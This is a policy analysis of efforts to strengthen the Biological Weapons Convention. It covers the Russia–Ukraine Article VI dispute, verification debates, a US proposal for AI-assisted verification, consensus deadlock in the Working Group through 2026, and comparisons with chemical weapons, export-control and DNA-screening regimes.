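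Russia then went to the UN Security Council with the first complaint any state had lodged under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of the Council's fifteen members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate. Russia used this admission to dismiss the office's assessment, arguing that it depended on Ukraine's own yearly reports, which the office could not check.

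On 2 November China and Russia voted for the resolution, and Britain, France and the United States voted against. The ten elected members all abstained, as they had agreed beforehand, so the resolution could not have reached the nine votes it needed however the permanent members voted. Some objected to the accusations, while others worried about setting a precedent for later investigations. Several had asked for a clearer mandate, which Russia did not provide.

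The public evidence for Russia's claims was poor, but neither procedure could have settled the matter even with better evidence. A consultative meeting has no investigators and can reach a conclusion only if everyone agrees, including the accuser and the accused. Article VI lets the Council investigate but doesn't say how, and the parties never wrote instructions. Investigators would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter, and because the relevant laboratories were partly under Russian control, no one could have shown that the evidence there was untouched.

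The same procedures would probably fail to resolve a well-founded accusation. In April 2021 the US State Department publicly concluded that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme, but it did not formally raise the matter under the BWC. Russia could have blocked any conclusion at a consultative meeting and vetoed a UN Security Council investigation.

The argument continued after the vote. At the review conference in December 2022, the two sides could not agree on how to describe these events, and the conference deleted the whole review of the treaty's articles from its final document. Russia repeated its allegations throughout 2023, while the United States said it considered the process "completed and closed", as Lentzos records. The conference still put verification back on the agenda, assigning it to the new Working Group.

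### Whether checks must be legally binding

China, Iran and Russia want a single legally binding agreement that covers verification. China would begin by reviewing the work of the 1990s, and Iran is mainly concerned with sanctions and access to technology. Russia wants agreed definitions, lists of pathogens and equipment, and limits on quantities. Such lists would be closer to a concrete rule than anything now in the treaty, but many Western governments oppose using them to judge compliance because whether the ban applies depends on the purpose of the work. Inspectors could still use a list to decide where to look, as long as no one assumed that anything left off it was lawful.

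India has also long supported a binding protocol and insists that verification must not discriminate between parties. If inspectors went only where someone suspected a breach, a country with powerful rivals could expect more visits than the countries accusing it. Routine visits to every party under the same criteria would treat states more equally, but they would cost much more, and inspectors would spend most of their time at laboratories that no one suspects.

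Russia has proposed that states also report military biological work that they carry out abroad. The rule would apply to everyone, but the United States would have the most to report because it has many overseas partnerships. A reasonable case for the rule is that a government could otherwise move sensitive work to another country and leave it out of its own report. Russia's allegations about U.S.-supported laboratories in Ukraine make it hard for American officials to consider the proposal on its merits.

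The United States, Britain and the EU prefer to proceed in steps but do not reject every binding duty. The EU could accept compulsory national declarations. In a paper for the Working Group, the Biden administration suggested looking at how to make some of the yearly reports a legal requirement. In November 2024 it and six other governments proposed an organisation that would, among other things, arrange for foreign officials to visit maximum-containment laboratories and become familiar with them. Littlewood and Lentzos called this paper more concrete than anything else put forward for over two decades.

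The United States still had the same objection to routine inspections as in 2001. Lentzos reports that it told the Working Group that regular inspections of biological sites "would not provide the information needed to verify a State Party's compliance". This is a strong argument against treating a clean inspection as proof, but a weaker one against inspections in general, since visits can deter cheating or raise useful questions without proving anything.

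Each side also suspects that the other's proposal is a way to avoid being checked. In 2023 Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a group of former Soviet states, rejected voluntary laboratory visits as a substitute for verification. American officials could see the demand for a complete protocol as safe to make, since Washington was likely to refuse it. According to CBW Events, by August 2026 delegates had not settled what a proposed follow-up group on verification would discuss, or whether the arrangements it considered could be legally binding.

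### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had resisted binding verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

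The White House published no plan. In October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to develop a "suite" of modern tools, especially AI, for the treaty's enforcement, verification and implementation. It submitted no working paper on the idea to the BWC meetings that December. Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics.

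The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect the two when he returned to verification at the end, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on Zanders's blog, The Trench. Zanders concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind. Fluegel agreed that AI would not solve verification by itself, but thought the speech had created a political opening that diplomats could use to win American support for other improvements to the treaty.

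Some of these uses could make checking easier. Software could compare thousands of pages of national reports with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, a task the support unit has far too few staff to do by hand. It might detect a discrepancy like Iraq's surplus growth medium much sooner than people would. But if a vaccine project and a weapons project leave the same records, better analysis of those records will not tell them apart. An alert would also only show where to look, and the BWC has no inspectors to send.

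A system that everyone can trust is even harder to deliver. Russia refused to accept the UN's assessment of Ukraine, and a government could more easily justify rejecting an accusation based on American software. Rival governments would all have to accept the system's training data, tests and operators, which would take much of the same negotiation that failed in 2001. At the Geneva event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would make sure that AI verification worked and maintain confidence in it. The American speakers sidestepped the questions.

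## Consensus decisions and the dispute over access to technology

Any new check on laboratories, whether carried out by people or software, needs the consent of every government at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting. Some governments care more about whether their vaccine plants can buy equipment abroad than about inspections, and they can withhold consent on one issue until they get concessions on the other. The treaty gives them a good argument because it both bans the spread of biological weapons and promises to share biological technology for peaceful purposes.

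### The bargain between Articles III and X

Most countries that joined the Convention had no biological weapons to give up. They gained some protection against others' weapons and the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X. Exporting countries made the same promise, but in practice they usually put Article III first.

Suppose a vaccine institute orders a large fermenter from a manufacturer in another country. The exporting government requires a licence for such equipment and refuses to grant one because the institute shares a site with a military medical school. The institute's government protests that the fermenter is for vaccines, that nobody has accused it of breaking the treaty, and that Article X entitles it to take part in the exchange of equipment for peaceful purposes. Neither government can prove whether the intended use is hostile or peaceful, for the same reasons that inspections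 reveal so little. The refusal stands because no body under the Convention hears such complaints.

Controls on equipment are also hard to target. Frederico Meyer, the Working Group's chair, told a Russian state outlet that someone could make a biological weapon in a brewery or a cheese factory (Sputnik Brasil's *Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial* (2026)). Export controls that covered all such equipment would apply to much of what the food industry uses.

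Review conferences have supported both governments in the fermenter dispute. They have called for export controls, but a text from the BWC Seventh Review Conference also reiterates that parties should not use Article III to impose "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers that are consistent with the Convention's aims. An exporter can accept this and still refuse the licence because it doubts that the transfer is consistent with those aims.

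Exporting countries want to keep the final decision on each sale, and many of them coordinate their export control lists through the Australia Group, an informal club. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. Exporters have the strongest case when a refusal rests on secret intelligence, which they can hardly show to the government they suspect. The importers' case is strongest in routine sales, where a refusal may have more to do with politics or commercial advantage than with security, and may delay a vaccine. A duty to give reasons would burden exporters little in routine sales but heavily in sensitive ones, and no government will say publicly which sales are sensitive.

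### Sanctions and the cooperation fund

Sanctions widen the dispute over licences. Diplomats use the term "unilateral coercive measures" for economic and trade restrictions that a state imposes without Security Council authorization. Iran and Cuba, both under heavy American sanctions, consider these measures a breach of the promise in Article X. The governments that impose them maintain that they are responding to other conduct, which is outside the scope of a treaty on biological weapons.

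In August 2026 Meyer asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. The Indian facilitator told the closing meeting that the small-room talks had included the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other, according to a United Nations transcript. India proposed a passage that took much of its wording from earlier review conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cuba wanted the text to mention "obstacles" to cooperation instead of "challenges". The United States was not ready to accept the passage.

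The next sentence concerned whether a proposed advisory group would write a factual report on cooperation under Article X. The draft used "should", the United States and Germany wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will", which would make the report compulsory. A compulsory report could become a regular list of complaints about refused exports, and the American delegate said she was worried about the implications of reporting.

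CBW Events reports that delegates agreed on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers after the facilitators rewrote it to restate the understandings of earlier review conferences. The dispute over transfers is one of the oldest in the Convention, and the same wording had not resolved it before.

Negotiators also disagree about who may pay into the cooperation fund. The draft report would create a mechanism for international cooperation, with a small steering group to run it and a trust fund to pay for its work. India recalled that the fund was originally going to draw on assessed contributions, the compulsory shares that members pay towards the treaty's costs. Negotiators made contributions voluntary to win consensus, and then had to decide who could contribute. The European Union is not a party to the Convention, and the Netherlands warned that if the EU could not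 pay into the fund, the Dutch government probably would not either. Every delegation that spoke on 18 August wanted a wide pool of donors except the United States, which objected without explaining why, in what looked like a change of policy.

Donors also want some say over their money. In February delegates discussed letting a state observe the steering group if it paid more than 10% of the annual target, with a threshold of 20% for donors that are not parties. Some thought this would give funders too much influence, and others thought funders would stay away without it. Russia objected because it opposes letting observers speak at any BWC meeting. Canada and South Africa, who led the talks on the fund, reported on 21 August that they had found no consensus.

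### Pathogens and vaccines at the World Health Organization

WHO's members are arguing over a similar exchange, in which countries that find dangerous microbes want a share of the medicines that others make from them. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratory network, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia feared that it would supply the virus and then be unable to afford the product. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which vaccine makers that receive samples commit to providing benefits such as donated doses. The framework covers only flu viruses that might cause a pandemic.

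The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences. The Assembly left the working details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and the agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt that annex.

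WHO member states were due to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026. *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), by the Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and health experts who reviewed the response to COVID-19, pointed out that governments had negotiated until the last minute in 2024 and 2025 and reached a deal both times. This time they missed the deadline. WHO (2026) announced that the World Health Assembly would consider extending the talks to May 2027, with the option of an earlier special session. In July a co-chair called the remaining issues "challenging" (The Microbiologist, 2026). Members held two more rounds in September and November, and after the latest one they reaffirmed May 2027 as their target (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

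The WHO talks missed their deadline even though two common explanations for the trouble at the BWC do not apply to them. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so no single government can block one. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, so American objections cannot have caused the delay. Deciding what a country should receive for sharing biological samples or data seems to be hard under any voting rule.

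The outcome also matters for biosecurity, because surveillance teams can recognise a dangerous strain only if somebody sends it to them. The same concern influenced the American advisory board in the ferret dispute.

### How consensus ties unrelated questions together

Under the consensus rule, the chair proposes a text and adopts it without a vote if no one objects. A government that dislikes a text can therefore let it pass by staying silent, which is easier than voting for it. The BWC does not require consensus, even for amendments, but the parties have chosen it for their review conferences, and the Working Group follows the same rule.

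Under majority voting, governments could decide on the cooperation mechanism and scientific advice separately. Under consensus, a government's only power is to object, and an objection gives it the most leverage when it blocks something others want. Many Western governments want a scientific advisory body, while many developing countries mainly want the cooperation mechanism, so neither group will let the other's project go first. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

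The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript of the afternoon of 18 August, records how a dispute over consensus delayed other decisions. Meyer asked delegates to confirm several passages on the scientific body that they had already accepted in informal talks. These covered the appointment of its officers, the topics it would discuss, and a list of up to ten replacement experts. Russia did not object to their content, but it refused to confirm them until other delegations confirmed a separate paragraph on the role of consensus, which Meyer had set aside. Russia's argument was fair as far as it went, because those delegations had accepted that paragraph informally too. But its refusal meant that the list of replacement experts had to wait until the parties settled the role of consensus.

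#### The arithmetic of unanimity

It is tempting to blame the number of states. Suppose that each of the 187 countries that belonged to the Convention in December 2024 accepts a text with a probability of 0.99, and that each decides independently. The probability that all of them accept is 0.99 multiplied by itself 187 times:

0.99^187 ≈ 0.15

Under consensus, a text that each government was independently 99% likely to accept would pass about 15% of the time. If each were 99.9% likely to accept it, the text would pass 83% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, each government would have to be about 99.94% likely to accept it.

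Governments do not decide independently, however. EU members coordinate their positions, as do many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, so their answers tend to match. Many delegations consist of one person who says little. Objecting alone is also embarrassing, and most governments will not do it over wording. A more realistic model might have 184 states that accept whatever the rest can accept, and three that each accept with a probability of 0.8. The text would then pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), or 80% of the time if the three always acted together, and adding another hundred accommodating states would not change either figure.

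The record fits this second model much better. Guthrie (2026) wrote in *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* that progress in February 2026 was "being held up by just a few delegations". He reported that nearly everyone he had spoken to supported the overall package despite disliking parts of it. In August he named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. That week the United States was also alone in refusing any wording on regional and gender balance among the experts, although Meyer reminded the room that "gender balance" was long-established UN language.

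Counting objectors probably understates the opposition, since a government that shares an objection can keep quiet while another makes it. Agreement among 186 governments may also make the final one's consent harder to get, because a government that knows its consent is the last one missing can ask for more in return.

### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva at the end of 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, delegates came close to creating the scientific and cooperation mechanisms immediately but were not ready. They instead set up the Working Group and asked it to recommend how to establish both.

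The conference gave the Group seven topics:

1. cooperation and assistance under Article X;
2. developments in science and technology;
3. confidence-building and transparency;
4. compliance and verification;
5. national implementation;
6. help for countries that face a biological attack, under Article VII;
7. the treaty's organisation and finances.

The parties gave the Group 60 working days, 15 in each of four years. They also agreed that all of them would meet for three days every year from 2023 to 2026 (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025).

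Russia objected on 12 December 2024, two years into the talks, and its objection alone was enough to halt them. The year ended without any recommendations. Work resumed in 2025, but the Group's seventh session that December ran out of time while delegates were starting on page 21 of the chair's 29-page draft (Guthrie, 2025). They arranged an extra week in February 2026, using days taken from the August session.

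By then the chair had a colour code. Green marked text that delegates had accepted in a formal meeting, and yellow marked text they had accepted only in informal talks. Square brackets enclosed proposals that somebody disputed. The share of accepted text became the standard measure of progress:

| Date | Share of the draft | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 session | About half | Green |
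| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow |
| 21 August 2026 | 98.2% | Green, yellow and bracketed |

The 98.2% is hardly a measure of agreement at all, since bracketed text is in the draft precisely because someone objects to it. Yellow text was not safe either, as the reversals of 17 August had shown. Part of the explanation is that informal talks take place in several small rooms at once, and a delegation of one or two people cannot be in all of them. On the last afternoon Australia asked for more time because it was seeing a compromise on transparency measures for the first time. (It sent word shortly afterwards that it could accept the paragraph.)

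Even green text is only "agreed ad referendum", meaning that delegations accept it on the assumption that everyone will later accept the whole document. If they do not, no government has to stand by what it accepted, as Guthrie explained before the August session. A delegation that has agreed to 93.5% of the report is therefore not committed to any of it until it agrees to the remaining 6.5%.

That remainder would fill less than two pages of a 29-page draft, but the percentage measures only length, not importance. A single sentence on whether the scientific body must decide by consensus would affect almost everything the body does. Meyer said in February that the remaining issues were political choices that no amount of clarification would settle.

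The Group can only make recommendations, so adopting the whole report would not put any measure into effect. The next review conference, due in 2027, would have to adopt the recommendations, again by consensus. Meyer warned in August that unless the text allowed that conference to put measures into effect at once, some might have to wait for the following one in 2032.

None of the recommendations under discussion would specify which experiments need special review. A scientific advisory body could perhaps examine questions such as the 2,000-fold gap between estimates of laboratory accidents, and a shared assessment by experts from many countries would be useful. But the body would only advise, and each government would still set its own threshold for special review.

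### What delegates left until last

During the August session, Meyer took three subjects off the full meeting's agenda so that the rest could move forward. The three were sanctions, the role of consensus, and the powers of the yearly meeting.

The argument about consensus concerns the bodies that the report would create. Some delegations wanted the scientific body to agree its reports unanimously, though many of them could accept a report that set out the experts' differing views side by side, according to Guthrie (2026), in *The BWC Working Group*. Others worried that tight rules would hamper the scientists, since scientific findings are not political decisions. On 21 August Pakistan secured agreement on two paragraphs by leaving out the words "by consensus" and postponing the question. When it tried this with another paragraph, Russia insisted on keeping brackets around the older wording,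 because it saw the whole passage as linked to the principle of consensus. The parties were also deciding these rules by consensus, so any government that values its veto can block a rule that would remove it.

Review conferences are five years apart, so the powers of the yearly meeting matter. All parties seem to accept that they should go on meeting once a year. Some delegations want the yearly meeting to oversee the new mechanisms and take decisions about them, while others want to leave decisions to the review conference. In 2016, a review conference failed to agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the next year's meeting, which adopted one. Supporters of a stronger yearly meeting can cite this as proof that it is able to take decisions, while opponents can answer that it did so only because a review conference had told it to.

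On 18 August, delegates disagreed over who should receive the scientific body's reports. Russia, citing the treaty's article on review conferences, wanted them to go to the review conference. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for a single meeting "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", and Germany, Singapore and Panama also wanted yearly reporting. Meyer had just asked the room to "remove the brackets" around a phrase, meaning that the words inside should stay, but several delegations thought he wanted them deleted. Undoing the mistake took so long that he complained, "we just lost half an hour for nothing."

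Smaller groups solved that problem within a day. The reports would go to all the parties every year, and the review conference would get a five-year compilation. This worked because delegates could agree on when governments would see the reports without deciding the constitutional question of which meeting had the power to act on them.

Negotiators usually take the easy paragraphs first, so the agreed share rises quickly and then slows down, and it is not surprising that these subjects came last. Fewer of the people in the room also had experience of the earlier talks. Guthrie noted in February that only a handful of those present had been through the preparatory work on scientific advice before the 2022 conference, because diplomats change posts every few years. Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, told the August session that he saw few faces from 2022.

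### The case for consensus

Some of the delegations that defended consensus in February regard it as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy. The best reason for it is that the Convention has no inspectorate or penalties of its own, so a government carries out a decision only if it has accepted it. If a majority had voted for inspections over the objections of the United States or Russia, the objectors would have stayed out, and the countries with the largest laboratories would have gone uninspected. The rule also prevents a large enough bloc from imposing the big powers' export policies on small countries, or small countries' policies on the big powers.

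Consensus sometimes produces results under bad conditions. In 2022 the treaty's parties agreed by consensus to put verification back on the agenda after 21 years, while two leading parties were accusing each other of breaking the treaty. On the last day of the August session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a paragraph on transparency measures, and both accepted a revised version that afternoon.

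This defence justifies consensus for new duties but not for every detail. Russia and America would still be bound by the treaty even if they had not consented to a list of substitute experts. A more selective rule could require consensus for anything that binds a state and allow a vote or a silence procedure for running the institutions. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a state objects in writing by a deadline, so each state keeps a veto but has to make the effort to use it. The draft already includes one such procedure for setting up temporary scientific groups. Governments that fear being outvoted on larger matters will resist going further, and they can block the change.

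Other arms treaties have the same difficulty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the United States and Russia opposed it. That conference also works by consensus, but its treaty has no Article X. The exchange of technology therefore makes agreement at the BWC harder, but taking the issue off the agenda would not guarantee agreement.

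### The tenth session

The Working Group opened its tenth and last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus on the report "this week" so that the review conference could act on it in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He argued that AI and other advances were making it easier to use biology for harm. Delegates were still discussing the scientific and cooperation mechanisms and a path towards stronger verification. Blick's *L'IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l'ONU* (2026), a Swiss news agency report from the same day, also describes the parties as still negotiating.

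As of that opening day, the Group had no agreed report. The timetable on UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) schedules 30 hours of meetings over five days. In February, Meyer had limited each delegation's first comment on a paragraph to three minutes. If every party used its full three minutes, first comments on a single paragraph would take more than nine hours.

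Meyer had sounded hopeful in September, when he told Sputnik Brasil that 93% of the text was "semi-approved". He also said that accusations between Washington and Moscow over alleged biological programmes were getting in the way, and that dialogue had been easier during the Cold War. Guthrie had noted in August that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time is very short, and that other negotiations had failed because too much was left to the last few days. Both happened recently in the WHO talks.

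The full membership is due to meet from 14 to 16 December and to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Bencini told delegates in August that if they failed, "the whole process risks imploding" and they would be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the Group. Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder about working through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a scientific body against a cooperation fund. But the Protocol covers only the use of weapons, so it would help governments investigate an attack without giving them a way to agree on rules for research.

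## Concrete rules that states did agree

Many of the governments that could not agree on which verb to use for the Tianjin guidelines have agreed elsewhere on lists of nerve agents, export licences for fermenters and criminal penalties for private weapon-makers. Some of these rules cover biology directly. The rules vary in how much they specify, and the people who agreed on them used very different procedures.

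### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it bans weapons by purpose, but it also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must report. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents, such as sarin, and the chemicals used in the final step of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with wider civilian uses.

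The treaty attaches quantities to these lists. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine or testing protective equipment. A government must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, check the declarations on site. They can also go to any member state to look for banned production, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements. The parties elect a 41-member Executive Council to oversee the work.

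Changing a schedule is easier than amending the treaty. A party proposes the change and the Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the yearly conference of all parties decides. It seeks consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds vote.

The parties first changed the schedules after an attack in England. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. The schedules did not list the agent. A second poisoning nearby in June led to a woman's death. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

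*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the negotiations that followed. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1, and in November Russia proposed five of its own. The Council adopted the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five items did not qualify. In April Russia challenged the first decision and Burundi challenged the second, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia revised its text, and on 27 November 2019 the parties adopted the two proposals together by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020 and brought novichoks and some carbamate nerve agents under the treaty's strictest reporting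 rules, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*.

This agreement is surprising because Russia was accused of the attack. But Russia had itself called for changes to the schedules in April 2018, and the final package included chemicals it had proposed. Russia also had no veto. In June 2018 the parties had voted, despite opposition from several states, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, according to CBW Events. The risk of losing a vote gives a government a reason to bargain beforehand, which probably helped.

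The CWC has been better at eliminating the weapons that states declare than those they hide. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which held more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and it lost some of its rights under the treaty. In May 2026 the head of the OPCW reported a "significant discovery" of munitions and equipment that the former Syrian government had never declared (Australia Group, 2026).

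Chemists can also work around a list. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. The CWC's general purpose criterion still made it an illegal weapon, but the reporting rules for Schedule 1 did not apply. Kelle therefore recommended that the parties reaffirm and clarify the criterion.

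### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, so fifteen governments made law for all the others, including those that had never joined the BWC. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this was quicker than making a treaty. The five permanent members had debated an American draft for months before the other ten joined in, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

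The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is fairly specific about the activities it covers but much vaguer about how strict the controls must be. Every state must prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, secure related materials, and control exports. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws and controls without defining either word. It encourages states to draw up control lists but does not provide one. Each government decides what is appropriate and reports to a committee of the Council's members, which has no inspectors.

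States had six months to send their first report. Twenty-one years later, in August 2025, 185 had done so and eight had not, according to UN Press. The Committee also compares each country's laws and other measures with a standard list of possible measures. A paper for its 2022 review found that states had on record 61% of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons, according to Feakes (2022). Biology may come last because ministries can copy nuclear and chemical controls from treaties that have inspectors and detailed annexes. Export controls are also patchy. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

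The Security Council used its decision-making power only at the start. The Committee approves its experts' proposals only if no member objects. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants strict control, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council. In March 2026 three of the nine expert posts were vacant. That month, British diplomats warned that consensus on the Committee's programme of work "cannot be taken for granted", according to the UK Government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. The Committee took more than two decades to publish its first guide to national export controls, and following the guide is voluntary.

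### The Australia Group

During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, UN investigators looking into chemical attacks found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. In response, fifteen states formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. The group extended its work to biological weapons in the early 1990s, according to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). It now has 42 countries and the European Union as participants.

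The group keeps five common lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The entries are specific enough for a licensing official to apply. For example, the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes complete laboratories that meet the criteria for biosafety levels 3 and 4 in WHO's manual. It cites the manual's 2004 edition, presumably because officials need a fixed threshold and the 2020 edition moved away from fixed levels.

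Participants can even agree on the wording of a single entry. In one round of changes, they replaced a reference to botulinum toxins with "botulinum neurotoxins", the more dangerous kind, and added dipropylamine, which is useful for making chemicals they had listed in 2020. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) describes these changes and put them into American law.

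The group decides everything by consensus, but between meetings it can use a silence procedure. In 2021 the participants used it to agree controls on software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The United States adopted the rule that October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). Each government still makes its own licensing decisions. Participants tell one another when they refuse a licence and follow a "no undercut" policy, which discourages them from making a sale that another participant has refused.

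Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the three other main export control groups. It is also the only one of the four that Russia does not belong to. Its lists are used outside the group too, since most states that introduced export controls after resolution 1540 use some version of them. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025 without joining, as Kazakhstan had done in 2015.

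There are no public figures on how well participants apply the lists, because the group keeps its refusals and discussions confidential. The lists depend on national enforcement, which can fail. Three companies in Belgium, a participant, exported 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the licences that sanctions required, according to RNZ (2018). Isopropanol is used to make both paint remover and sarin. The companies said they had not known about the requirement and alleged that customs officials knew about the shipments. They allegedly broke sanctions rules, not rules based on the group's lists, but both kinds of rule depend on exporters following them and customs officers enforcing them.

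Outsiders often consider the Australia Group illegitimate because it makes rules that affect them without their consent. Since 2021 China has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, which many governments understood as criticism of the export control groups. None of the Australia Group's members voted for the resolutions, but Kazakhstan did each time.

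### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening of DNA orders began in the private sector. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed software that companies could use to check orders for dangerous sequences (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers. American officials later issued voluntary guidance, and the current version recommends that makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory, also check sequences and customers (ASPR, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*).

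The United States first required DNA screening through research grants. In April 2024 the White House science office told federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

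The new policy settles all four parts of a concrete rule for the buyers it covers. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and maintain both the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get around their checks. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a violation.

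The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. It does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy would not have covered the team that made horsepox in Canada with a drug company's money.

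Major American DNA companies support a law requiring screening across the whole market. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* of June 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to customers in the United States to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. Congress had not passed it or the related House bill when the November policy came out.

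### Which conditions made agreement possible

| Rule | Activity covered | Threshold | Who decides | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons, plus work with listed chemicals | Quantities set for each schedule | The parties and the Council, by vote if necessary | Declarations and inspections |
| Resolution 1540 | Private access to weapons and related materials | "Appropriate effective" controls | Each state | Reports to a committee |
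| Australia Group | Exports of listed items | Technical specifications | All participants on the lists, each state on licences | National licensing and customs |
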